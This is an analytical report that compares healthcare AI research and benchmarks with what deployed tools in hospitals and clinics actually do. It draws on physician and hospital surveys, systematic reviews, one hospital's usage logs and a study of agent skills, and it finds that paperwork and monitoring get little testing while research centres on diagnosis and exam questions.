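# Gaps between what healthcare AI research evaluates and what deployed healthcare AI tools do

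## Kinds of healthcare AI tool and ways of testing them

Healthcare AI is software that does part of the skilled work of caring for patients or running hospitals and clinics. It dates back to the 1970s, when the program MYCIN advised doctors on antibiotics using rules written by experts. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) traces its development from there to the image-recognition systems of the late 2010s, which matched specialists at narrow tasks such as screening for diabetic eye disease, and then to the language models of the 2020s, which passed exams modeled on medical licensing tests. Software of these kinds now also drafts doctors' notes, fills in insurance forms and predicts which patients will miss an appointment.

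Research concentrates on diagnosis and medical knowledge, while much of the everyday use is in paperwork, patient monitoring and patient education. This raises the questions of how much is known about the safety of tools in those less tested jobs, and how far a good result in diagnosis can count as evidence for them. Asking these questions properly requires names for the jobs, the tools and the tests.

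### Functions

A function is the job a tool does in care. The main ones are these:

| Function | The tool's job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Working out what is wrong with a patient | Listing the likely causes of a chest pain |
| Treatment planning | Turning a diagnosis into a plan and orders for one patient | Checking a new drug against the patient's other medicines |
| Documentation | Writing or changing the official clinical record | Drafting the note of a visit |
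| Administration | Managing the logistics and money of care | Asking an insurer to approve a scan |
| Monitoring | Following a patient over time to catch a change | Warning a nurse that a patient may be getting worse |
| Patient education | Giving patients health information they can understand and use | Explaining how to look after a wound at home |

Several of these definitions follow *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for language models. The team sorted 121 medical tasks under five headings and asked 29 clinicians to check a draft of the scheme. The clinicians matched 96.7% of the subheadings to the headings the team had intended. This is reassuring, although 26 of the 29 worked at Stanford, as did most of the team.

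The boundaries between categories are still unclear. *MedHELM* has no category for monitoring and puts predicting a patient's decline under clinical decision support, alongside diagnosis, while *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives patient monitoring its own label. *MedHELM* classes identifying patients for hospice care as administration, though doing so depends on judging how long someone has to live. A drafted reply to a patient's message both adds to the record and informs the patient. A tool's label indicates roughly what the tool is for, but not how much clinical judgment the task requires.

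### Scores, text and actions

Tools also differ in what they produce. A predictive model takes data about a patient and returns a category or a risk score, such as a 30% chance of being readmitted to hospital within a month. ASTP, the US federal office for health information technology, found that in 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' records and orders.

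A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that is trained on text and can read and write language. It takes in a question, a transcript or a patient's chart and returns prose. Errors in prose are much harder to list in advance than errors in a risk score, which can only be too high or too low. A paragraph can leave out an allergy, include an invented symptom, or be accurate but worded in a way the patient misunderstands.

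An agent is an AI system that works through several steps and can use software tools or keep a record of its progress. Usually an LLM works in a loop, making a plan, calling a tool, taking in the result and revising the plan. In a medical imaging example from Fan and colleagues, a model on its own may interpret a scan and write the report, while an agent may also run a separate program that outlines a lesion, fetch the patient's history and the relevant guideline, and combine all of it. Developers can adapt an agent to a particular job with an agent skill, which is a shareable folder of instructions that sometimes includes scripts.

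Danger doesn't necessarily rise from tools that produce scores to those that produce text to those that take actions. A chatbot that can't take actions can still persuade someone having a heart attack to stay at home. Xu and colleagues used an LLM to rate 557 public healthcare skills on a five-level scale of autonomy and, separately, on whether the output has no clinical impact, informs a health decision, influences it or drives it. Of the 56 skills that drive decisions, 23 were at the second-lowest level of autonomy, where the agent only assists. The LLM rated the skills from their developers' descriptions, so the ratings reflect what developers designed the skills to do, and the study didn't observe any patients.

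### Naming a disease and getting a scan approved

Some models read a written case and name a disease. The case is a paragraph about a patient's age, symptoms and test results, written by someone who made sure it included the needed facts. A test compares the model's answer with an answer key. In a clinic, a doctor checks the answer with the patient in the room and can ask more questions. A wrong diagnosis harms the patient if the doctor believes it, because the wrong treatment follows or the right one comes late.

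*HealthAdminBench* tests agents on prior authorization, the approval an insurer must give before it will cover a treatment or test. Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) built it after more than 100 hours of watching staff do this work. The agent receives an order for a scan, the patient's chart, the insurance details and the insurer's web form. It has to find the diagnosis codes in the chart, enter them on the insurer's site, attach the right clinical notes, submit the request and record the authorization in the EHR. In some cases it has to notice that the insurer wants simpler treatment tried before it will pay for imaging. In others it should stop because a document is missing or invalid.

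The agent's output is a form submitted to the insurer. A member of staff may check it first, and the insurer's reviewer then judges it using only what the agent sent. A doctor may not be involved at that point. The agent can harm the patient even if it makes no errors about the disease. One omission can void the whole submission, so that the scan happens weeks late or not at all, and the patient may be the first to notice.

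### Tests, from the cheapest to the most demanding

Exam questions are the cheapest way to test a model. The best-known set, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. By 2025, models were scoring about 99% on tests of this sort. MedQA is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In *MedHELM*, Bedi and colleagues estimated that running one model through all 35 of their benchmarks cost at most $805 to $1,806, depending on the model.

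Testing with written cases takes more work, particularly when the model must answer in its own words, because someone has to grade the answers. *MedHELM* uses a jury of three LLMs as the grader. On 56 answers, the jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the agreement between pairs of clinicians was 0.43. So the jury grades about as well as a clinician, but neither figure is high, and the sample is too small for the difference between them to mean much.

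Simulated software lets a tester see what an agent does as well as what it writes. *HealthAdminBench* imitates an EHR, two insurers' websites and a fax system, all filled with invented patients. Its 135 tasks contain 1,698 checks, and an agent passes a task only if it passes every check; the best agent passed a little over a third of the tasks. The benchmark leaves out login codes, session timeouts and CAPTCHAs, all of which a deployed agent would meet. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) tests other kinds of work, including diagnosis, specimen assessment and data management, and the best agent succeeded 57.3% of the time. Researchers can also run a tool on old patient records, which tests it on messy, real data from patients whose outcomes are already settled.

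In silent running (also called a silent trial or shadow mode), the tool processes data from real patients as they arrive, but nobody treating them sees its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a case from the British National Health Service (NHS). The evaluators hid the AI's findings from radiologists, reviewed them afterwards and used the results to prepare the system's safety documents. Silent running can reveal data in the wrong format, slow responses and poor accuracy on a hospital's actual patients. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that it can't directly establish whether the tool saves anyone work. It also can't show what clinicians would have done with the output, since they never saw it.

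*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025 but no formal guidelines for conducting them. Nearly all the studies reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the tool's output against what clinicians at the site found to be true. Agents that take actions are harder to test silently. For example, if testers stop an agent from submitting requests to an insurer, they can't find out how the insurer would have responded.

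A randomized trial assigns a tool to patients or clinicians at random and compares outcomes between the groups. It is the most direct way to learn whether a tool changes outcomes, but it is expensive, as *AI as an intervention* notes. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which discusses models that would choose heart-rhythm drugs, proposes a smaller study between silent running and the trial, to see how clinicians use the tool and whether they show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues) found 86 trials, of which 81% reported a positive main result. However, the trials leaned heavily towards medical imaging, and trials with disappointing results may be less likely to be published.

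Monitoring a tool after launch means checking for harm and for drift, a change over time in patients, data or practice that makes the tool less accurate. Healthcare Dive reported that 79% of US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 told the federal survey they evaluated or monitored it after launch, though ASTP adds that fewer did so for all or most of their models. It is less clear how hospitals use the results. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* finds no agreed rule for when a worrying signal should trigger a formal re-evaluation, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt or retire their models.

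This order is not a ranking of tools. Fan and colleagues, who use a similar five-step ladder, warn that a test on a higher step is closer to routine practice but doesn't by itself establish that a tool is safe or effective. A poorly run trial that measures the wrong outcome can be less informative than a careful simulation.

### What a safety claim contains

Safety cases, which engineers write in other dangerous industries, can also help in assessing healthcare AI tools. The practice dates from 1965, when the British nuclear industry formally adopted it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition, in which a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the argument has to be about outcomes, so having run the best available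 tests is not enough.

NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* defines clinical safety as the elimination of unacceptable clinical risk to patients, so someone must first decide what risk is acceptable. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes separate duties for the manufacturer of a health IT system and for the organization that uses it. Separate duties make sense because a manufacturer can't know every ward where its product will be used.

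A safety claim therefore needs four parts: the function, the users, the setting and the harm that those responsible will tolerate. For example, a hospital might claim that when nurses on its general wards use an alert to decide whom to see first, the alert will miss no more than one in fifty of the patients who go on to deteriorate. If families used the same alert at home, the claim would need new evidence. Test scores usually leave out how much harm is tolerable. A model that is right in 95% of cases gets the same score whether its errors in the rest are slight or lethal.

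### Construct validity and external validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for things like intelligence and depression, which can't be measured directly. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) applied it to MedQA. They matched each exam question to ten real clinical notes in which a doctor had settled on the same drug or diagnosis, then tested seven models on both the questions and the notes.

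GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right and 28% of the real cases. On the real cases whose matching exam question it had answered correctly, it got 29% right, so success on an exam question barely predicted success on the matching case. This result is limited because GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes and because, as the researchers concede, two cases that share a diagnosis may otherwise have little in common. The models are also old by now, so the percentages don't show what current models can do, but the method of matching exam questions to real cases is still useful.

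External validity is the degree to which a test result holds for other tasks, people and places. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed a randomized trial in which people used LLMs to help work out what was wrong with them. Given complete cases written by doctors, the models identified the condition 95% of the time. This fell to 83% when the questions were in patients' own words, and to 64% in a back-and-forth conversation. Real users who talked to the models and then decided for themselves identified the condition 34% of the time, no better than people without an LLM.

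Raman and colleagues argue that a better benchmark could have exposed the first 31 points of that fall, because they come from the form of the questions and the conversation. They treat this as a matter of construct validity. The last 30 points depend on what people do with an answer, so only a study of people can measure them. The split is rough because those 30 points are the remainder, and it comes from a single trial.

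A tool's performance depends on where it is used as well as on who uses it. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap in knowledge. For administrative work, local differences can include the websites an agent has to use. The two insurers' sites in *HealthAdminBench* have different layouts and policies, and an agent that gets a scan approved on one may still fail on the other.

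## What deployed tools are used for

Most of the evidence on everyday use comes from surveys of American doctors and hospitals, and one Belgian hospital has published a breakdown of what its staff asked an AI assistant to do. The surveys generally rank paperwork among the top uses, but their totals differ widely, largely because some count doctors who use a tool and others count hospitals that have one anywhere on site.

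### What doctors say they use

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) is the most detailed source on doctors' own habits. The association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026. It gave them a list of 17 possible uses of AI and asked which they currently incorporate into their practice. 1,342 answered that question, and these were the most common answers:

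| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' portal messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Assistive diagnosis ranks seventh among uses, and it grew by five percentage points while the use of AI for research summaries tripled. The order may not change soon. Among doctors who thought each use relevant to their work, 45% used AI for diagnosis or expected to by the end of 2026, compared with 70% for research summaries.

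The most common use, in the top row, is looking up the standard of care for a disease. This is neither paperwork nor diagnosis, and it draws on the same medical knowledge as exam questions. It is arguably closer to existing tests than any other use in the table, which complicates the claim that research tests the wrong things. However, exam scores don't measure whether a tool's summary leaves out the one trial that disagrees with the others.

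The American Medical Association's press release on this survey, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. The figure for use in the full report is 72%, the share of physicians who picked at least one use from the list. The 81% also includes another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers, and the report labels this total "any awareness or use".

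The claim that use has more than doubled since 2023 has the same problem. The 2023 figure was 38%, but doctors had no option that year to say they were unsure. The fair comparison is 38% with 72%, slightly less than double. Even that comparison is rough, because the association has since lengthened the list of uses and begun counting partly completed questionnaires.

The doctors reported all of this themselves, and the association did not check their answers against what their employers had installed. Taking part was voluntary, so doctors interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. The categories also overlap. A doctor with an ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a visit and drafts the note, could tick "progress notes", "visit notes" or both, so adding the rows does not give a total for documentation. Doctors can also report only the tools they see. A model that predicts which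 patients will miss an appointment runs before the doctor arrives, and the association did not survey schedulers, billing staff or nurses.

Doctors see even less of patients' AI use. In the same survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients were probably using AI for health questions, but only 8% said most of their patients told them about it. Logs from consumer chatbots are better evidence of this use than doctors' guesses.

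### What hospitals report

Hospital managers know about some tools that doctors never see. The 71% figure for predictive AI comes from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal data brief based on a yearly American Hospital Association survey. The association sends the survey to hospital chief executives and asks that whoever knows most about the hospital's health IT fill it in. About half of hospitals replied in 2024. The question about predictive AI covered only models that show their output in the EHR, so it missed ambient scribes and other tools that generate text.

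In both 2023 and 2024, about nine in ten hospitals with predictive AI used it to forecast how inpatients would fare, for instance by spotting early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The growth was in administrative uses. The share using it to simplify or automate billing rose from 36% to 61%, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%.

There is now a newer round. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed answers from 2,203 hospitals collected between April and October 2025. They found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI, which matches the doctors' headline number only by coincidence. Generative AI, the kind that produces new text, was in 77% of hospitals and predictive AI in 69%. The questionnaire listed 16 uses, which sort roughly by function as follows:

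| Function | Share of all hospitals using AI for it, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Documentation | Ambient scribes 73%; discharge summaries 34%; chart summaries for nursing handoff 33%; chart summaries when a patient moves between care settings 26% |
| Monitoring | Predicting inpatients' health or risks 70%; finding high-risk outpatients 59%; following health, for example through wearables 39% |
| Diagnosis and treatment planning | Help with reading medical images 55%; clinical decision support 54%; recommending treatments 41% |
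| Administration | Scheduling 53%; billing procedures 53%; suggesting billing codes 45%; prior authorization requests 30% |
| Communication with patients | Portal messages 42%; chatbots for patients 32% |

Hospitals that used AI for at least one of the 16 listed purposes used it for about nine of them. So the typical adopter uses AI for both diagnosis and paperwork. The list has no separate option for patient education, although a chatbot or a portal message may provide some.

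Billing tools probably spread between the 2024 and 2025 survey rounds, from about 43% of all hospitals to 53%. The 2024 round reported 61%, but that is a share of hospitals that already had predictive AI, so the 43% is a conversion to the same base as the 2025 figure. Some of the rise will come from the wording, since the 2025 question also counted tools outside the EHR.

The same change of wording exaggerates the rise of generative AI. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals had generative AI built into the EHR in 2024 and that another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. Richwine and colleagues compare this with 77% in 2025 and conclude that adoption more than doubled and far exceeded the plans. But the 2024 study counted only tools built into the EHR, and the matching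 figure for 2025 is 61%. That is still nearly double in a year, which is very fast for hospital software, but it is only slightly above the 56% that the hospitals' plans implied.

### How far a "yes" goes

In these surveys, a hospital answers "yes" whether it gives an AI scribe to six doctors in one clinic or to everyone. Poon, Lemak and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, also asked about the stage of adoption. In the fall of 2024, they surveyed the 67 members of the Scottsdale Institute, a collaborative of non-profit US health systems, and 43 completed the survey. Each member gave one answer for its whole organization on each of 37 uses.

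Ambient notes were the only use that all 43 health systems had at least started working on. Seventeen were still developing or piloting them, 20 had deployed them in limited areas, and six had deployed them fully. By comparison, 20 systems had fully deployed tools for early detection of sepsis. The group is small and its members are larger than the average US health system, so these numbers don't represent the country as a whole. But they suggest that many of the 73% of hospitals with ambient scribes in 2025 had probably only partly rolled them out.

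Poon and colleagues also asked why the systems wanted AI. Reducing the burden on staff was among the top two goals for 72% of them, ahead of patient safety and quality at 56%. This partly explains why scribes spread so quickly. Who sells the software is another part of the explanation. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using an EHR made by Epic, the market leader, were about 20 percentage points more likely to have either kind of AI than similar hospitals with other EHRs. Hospitals that used AI models from their EHR's developer reported about 2.5 more uses than those that didn't. These are only correlations, but they are consistent with hospitals using AI for whatever their existing software offers.

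### How many hospitals check their models

Chang and colleagues also reported that, in 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 74% had done so for bias, close to the 79% that monitored models after launch. These figures include hospitals that checked only a few of their models. Fewer hospitals checked all or most of them: 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% for monitoring after launch. Between 15% and 21% of hospitals, depending on the kind of check, said they didn't know.

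Among hospitals in larger systems, 76% had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. Independent hospitals are also less likely to have predictive AI (37% compared with 86%), which limits how many of their patients are exposed to unchecked models.

A bigger weakness of these rates is that they don't show which functions have safety evidence, because the questionnaire asked what share of its models a hospital had evaluated, not which ones. A hospital that had tested its sepsis alert and readmission score, but not its billing model, would answer "most". Hospitals probably test clinical models more often than administrative ones, but the survey can't confirm this. The rates also cover only predictive models, so they exclude the ambient scribe, now the most widespread tool.

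Everson and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how careful adopters of generative AI are. They grouped hospitals with predictive AI by how many of the three kinds of check they carried out on most or all of their models. In 2024, 61% of hospitals that did just one kind already had generative AI, compared with 40% of those that did all three. Another 40% of the hospitals that did all three planned to get it within a year. This looks like caution among the more thorough hospitals, but adoption was lowest, at 28%, among hospitals that did none of the checks consistently, so less checking doesn't always go with faster adoption.

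In Poon and colleagues' survey, 74% of health systems always measured whether staff were using an AI tool, but only 17% always measured whether it affected groups of patients differently. A more recent survey by the research firm KLAS and the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, found a similar gap between using AI and evaluating it. According to Pennic's *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (2026), 93% of health systems deploy AI, but under half have a dedicated data environment for testing it. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) says the survey reached "more than two dozen" leaders, so each response shifts the result by several percentage points.

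### What one hospital's staff asked for

Usage logs record what people did with a tool, including things they might forget or not admit in a survey. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an LLM assistant that Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built into its EHR. The assistant can read a patient's chart, fetch documents from other hospitals in the region and search the medical literature. The hospital opened it to physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people started 14,910 conversations with it between May and October 2025.

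Requests for a specific piece of information, such as an old test result or a drug dose, were the largest group of conversations, at 36.8%. Summaries made up 26.5% and note writing 20.7%. Clinical decision support, the category closest to diagnosis, made up 11.0%. The rest were translations, formatting and other tasks.

Requests for a diagnosis were more common in the pilot, when 28 senior physicians tried the assistant for a month. In a quarter of their 482 conversations, they asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. One doctor asked why a patient's oxygen level had dropped, and the assistant suggested tuberculosis, which the team hadn't considered. The share may have fallen from 25% to 11% because volunteers experiment with a new tool in ways that ordinary users don't. It may also have fallen because the later group included nurses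 and students, and because the categories changed slightly between the two counts.

An LLM sorted the pilot conversations using only their titles and first messages, so a chat that began as a search and turned into a discussion of the diagnosis would count as a search. This would matter less after the pilot if the hospital used the same method, because users then sent an average of only 1.4 messages per conversation. A more serious limitation is that the hospital designed the assistant around what its physicians had asked for in workshops, mainly better access to information, so it will mostly attract requests to find information. The data also come from only one hospital.

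The labels also hide some clinical judgment. During the pilot, geriatricians asked the assistant for the data needed to calculate a patient's risk of bleeding, a request that counts as information retrieval. The assistant found the raw data correctly but misinterpreted parts of the score, for example by missing that one item refers to active bleeding. This error of clinical reasoning, made in response to a clerical request, could affect whether a patient gets a blood thinner. Even at 11%, requests for decision support come to about ten a day.

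The hospital's own testing shows the mismatch between tests and use. Before updating the model, the hospital runs MedQA exam questions and its own standardized tasks. A group of physicians then tries the new version on real cases before everyone gets it. MedQA can cover little of the searching and summarizing that make up most of what users want, though the in-house tasks and the physicians' trial can cover both. Once the assistant was in routine use, the hospital learned little about errors from users, who rated fewer than 1% of its answers. Of the 190 ratings, 100 were negative. Griot and colleagues doubt that voluntary feedback is enough to supervise such a tool and suggest checking random samples of conversations.

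### Imaging, the large exception

The main use is different if deployed tools are defined as authorized medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized, and most of them are software for medical imaging. Someone who knew only that list would conclude that healthcare AI is used mainly for diagnosis and that research on diagnosis matches what deployed tools do.

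The list is a poor guide to use because it shows which products may be sold, not how many hospitals bought them. It also leaves out most scribes, scheduling models and billing tools, which generally don't count as medical devices. But the surveys confirm that imaging AI is widespread. It was the most widely deployed of the 37 uses in Poon and colleagues' survey, where 90% of health systems had it in at least limited areas and 17 systems had deployed it fully. Richwine and colleagues found that 55% of individual hospitals had it in 2025. The lower figure makes sense because half of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and each answer in Poon and colleagues' survey covered every hospital in a system.

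More than half of hospitals use AI to read images, but only 17% of doctors use it for diagnosis, probably because radiologists read scans for the other doctors. A single program in the radiology department can affect thousands of patients even if few of the hospital's doctors ever open it. Counting the doctors who use diagnostic AI therefore understates how much it is used, while counting authorized devices overstates it.

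Diagnostic uses may also be growing. The American Hospital Association's *4 Health Systems Transforming Care with AI* (2026) describes health systems increasingly deploying AI for diagnosis, though administrative uses are growing fastest. Its examples include a digital stethoscope that helps identify a form of heart failure linked to pregnancy. These are success stories from the association's own members, so they are better evidence that such uses are possible than that they are common.

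In Poon and colleagues' survey, only five health systems, 19% of those working on AI for diagnosis, reported a high degree of success with it, compared with 53% for documentation. These are the opinions of executives, half of them chief medical, health or clinical information officers, and an AI scribe that doctors like is easier to call a success than a diagnostic program that catches a few extra tumors a year.

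Imaging is an exception to the gap between what research evaluates and what deployed tools do, but it accounts for only part of the research. The randomized trials focus heavily on imaging, so they fit this use. The use of imaging tools does much less to justify testing LLMs on exam questions and written cases, because outlining a lesion on a scan and naming a disease from a written description are very different tasks, even though both are called "diagnosis".

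### Tools that hospitals drop or refuse

Adoption surveys count tools that hospitals have, including some they later drop. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, November 2026) reported that health systems were dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic had made redundant. The examples include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI fall cameras at Renown. Neither is a diagnostic tool, and a hospital that bought either in 2025 would have raised that year's adoption figures.

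In October 2026, technology executives at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other systems explained which uses of AI they still refuse, in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026). The adoption surveys don't distinguish such refusals from slow starts. In Poon and colleagues' 2024 data, 20 health systems reported no activity on AI triage and 23 reported none on software that adjusts the reading level of a text, but they may have rejected these tools or just not started using them.

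Reluctance about autonomy may last longer. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* reports a survey in which 75% of health system leaders relied on human validation of AI output, and 62.5% named misinterpreted data as the top risk of running AI without oversight. The published percentages are all multiples of 12.5, as they would be if eight people had responded, so they deserve little weight. Deployment seems consistent with this reluctance, however. *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026), written by consultants, puts the share of health systems that have deployed agents at 3%.

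## What research studies, compared with the tools people build

A systematic review that appeared in *JAMA* in 2025 gives a baseline for what researchers were testing before most hospitals had generative AI. The reviewers looked for studies that evaluated LLMs on healthcare tasks between January 2022 and February 19, 2024, and found 519. They labeled each one with the task or tasks it tested, so a study can count in more than one row here:

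| Task tested | Share of the 519 studies |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, for example licensing exam questions | 44.5% |
| Diagnosis | 19.5% |
| Patient education | 17.7% |
| Treatment recommendations | 9.2% |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.8% |
| Writing referrals | 0.6% |
| Assigning billing codes | 0.2% |
| Writing prescriptions | 0.2% |

The last four rows include at most nine studies. Only four studies tested note writing, which is now the most common use of AI that American hospitals report.

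Only 5% of the studies used data from real patient care, and the rest relied on exam questions, written cases or questions experts made up. Of the studies, 84.2% tested question answering and 8.9% tested summarizing, although hospital staff often ask for summaries. Fan and colleagues, who cite the same review, add that 95.4% of the studies used accuracy as the main measure. Only 4.6% considered deployment, and 1.2% checked whether a model's estimates of its own uncertainty were accurate.

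About 92 studies tested patient education, nearly as many as tested diagnosis, despite the common complaint that researchers study little besides diagnosis. The reviewers sorted the studies' quality measures into seven categories, such as accuracy, comprehensiveness and bias, but had no category for whether patients understood the answers. So by early 2024 researchers had graded a lot of health information written by chatbots, but probably knew much less about what patients did with it.

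The review is a poor guide to monitoring and imaging. It covered only LLMs, but the tools that warn hospitals about deteriorating patients are mostly predictive models. It also left out studies that combined text with images.

### Studies of agents

Research on agents has grown quickly since 2024, too late for the *JAMA* review to include much of it. For *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched five databases in October 2025, assessed 682 of 1,106 records in detail and kept 223 studies. Most of the researchers on the agent skills study also worked on this survey, and they later used its labels for comparison.

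To be included, a study had to have a healthcare purpose and describe a system that did at least one of the following: work in a loop, call outside tools, keep a memory between steps, coordinate several agents, or make a plan and carry it out. Asking a chatbot a medical question didn't qualify, so this rule excludes most of the exam-question studies that dominate the *JAMA* review, except those that gave the questions to an agent. A smaller share of pure knowledge tests among agent studies would therefore reflect the inclusion rule as much as any change in researchers' interests.

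Seven of the authors practiced labeling together on ten papers. Then one person labeled each paper and a second reviewed the labels. A paper could have several labels for its task, as well as labels for its data, medical field and testing method.

The survey also sorted studies by evaluation setting:

| Evaluation setting | Studies |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 103 |
| Simulation | 38 |
| Old clinical data | 30 |
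| Pilot in a clinic, under close supervision | 6 |
| Prospective study with real patients | 6 |

These add up to 183, which leaves 40 of the 223 studies unaccounted for. Some works the survey discusses propose rules or frameworks and don't test a system, which may explain part of the difference. Of the 183, 77% went no further than a benchmark or a simulation. Across all functions, only 12 studies put an agent into live clinical work.

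### Whether the balance has moved

Other reviews from 2026 give some idea of where research is heading, though they use different categories and are hard to compare with the *JAMA* review. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) covered 78 LLM studies up to April 2026. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) used a strict definition of an agent, as a system that plans, acts and corrects itself, and included 43 studies. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 28 reports, 23 of them from 2026.

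| Review | Decision support | Documentation or workflow | For patients | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and Rosa, 78 LLM studies | 35% | Documentation and summaries 27%; administration 5% | 26% | Research 8% |
| Njei and colleagues, 43 agent studies | 42% | Workflow and automation 40% | Conversational agents 19% | None |
| Nursing review, 28 reports | 39% | No separate category | 7% | Education and training 36%; robots and simulation 18% |

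Decision support comes first in all three reviews. It is their closest category to diagnosis, but it is broader because it also covers treatment and, in the nursing review, operational decisions.

The share of studies on documentation has probably grown. Ferreira and Rosa's 27% includes summaries, while the 0.8% in the *JAMA* review covers only note writing, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Adding every summarizing study in the *JAMA* review, whatever it summarized, would raise its figure to only about 10%. The rise from there to 27% is large, but some of it may come from how Ferreira and Rosa chose and classified studies. They included conceptual frameworks and systematic analyses as well as tests, and they put each study in a single category. They had no category for exam knowledge, so their review can't show whether the share of those studies has fallen.

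Research on administration is still scarce. Ferreira and Rosa found four studies, so one or two more would change the percentage a lot. The 40% for workflow in Njei and colleagues' review does not contradict this, because their workflow assistants include systems that plan laboratory experiments and extract data from biological tests, which a hospital's billing office mostly would not use.

The nursing review found little work on monitoring or patient education, although nurses do a great deal of both. Only two of its 28 reports were about giving patients information or helping them find their way to care. In the ten reports on "education or training", the learners were mostly nursing staff, educators and students. Several of the 28 reports came from the same team or described the same system, so the number of independent projects is smaller than 28.

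Fan and colleagues' review is the largest and most recent, with 557 studies of medical agents up to July 2026. They list diagnosis among the most frequently investigated uses and describe work for patients as less mature, but they give no percentages by function. Their categories would make it hard to calculate percentages for the functions that matter here. Interpreting images, analyzing images, diagnosis, health records, drug safety, and trials and research have separate headings, while administration, monitoring and patient education mostly share a final heading for other workflows. The table of example systems, which is only illustrative, includes one for talking with patients and none for scheduling, billing or insurance. A researcher who relied on such categories could easily miss how little work there is on a function that has no heading.

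Use of real data has probably grown. In Ferreira and Rosa's review, 27% of studies compared a model's output with old patient charts, and 11% involved real clinical use. In the survey of 223 agent studies, 42 of the 183 with a stated setting (23%) used real clinical data or a live clinic. The figures from both reviews are well above the 5% in the *JAMA* review, although the definitions differ. Evidence on safety hasn't kept up. Only 11% of the studies in Ferreira and Rosa's review described monitoring after launch, and Njei and colleagues found that agent studies rarely measured safety or patient outcomes.

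Clinical trials had a different mix from the start. Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models in medicine*, found 27 registered trials of LLMs, only five of which had published results. They classed 11 as patient care, eight as decisions and diagnosis, four as data handling and four as research assistance. Patient care was the largest category, but only three of the 27 trials let patients use a model directly to learn something. It is hard to conclude much from these categories because they are so loose. The "patient care" trials include one of a simulated patient for training students, and the "data handling" trials include one that used ChatGPT as a study aid in orthopedics.

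### The skills on ClawHub

To find out what developers build, Xu and colleagues studied agent skills, which are shareable folders of instructions. On April 20, 2026, they copied the listings for 58,159 skills from ClawHub, a large public platform. They used GPT-5-mini, a small language model, to pick out skills mainly about medical care, running health services or related science, based on each skill's name and description. They instructed it to exclude general fitness and wellness skills and any ambiguous ones. After they removed duplicates, 557 skills remained, about 1% of the total.

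Most of these skills are very simple. The median skill has four files and 647 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process), or about one to two pages of text. A few are real software packages, and the largest has 115 files.

Patients and other consumers are the intended users of 37.1% of the skills, researchers of 22.4%, clinicians of 20.3% and hospital administrators of 12.1%. Of the 209 skills whose target country the model could identify, 128 are for mainland China and 42 for the US.

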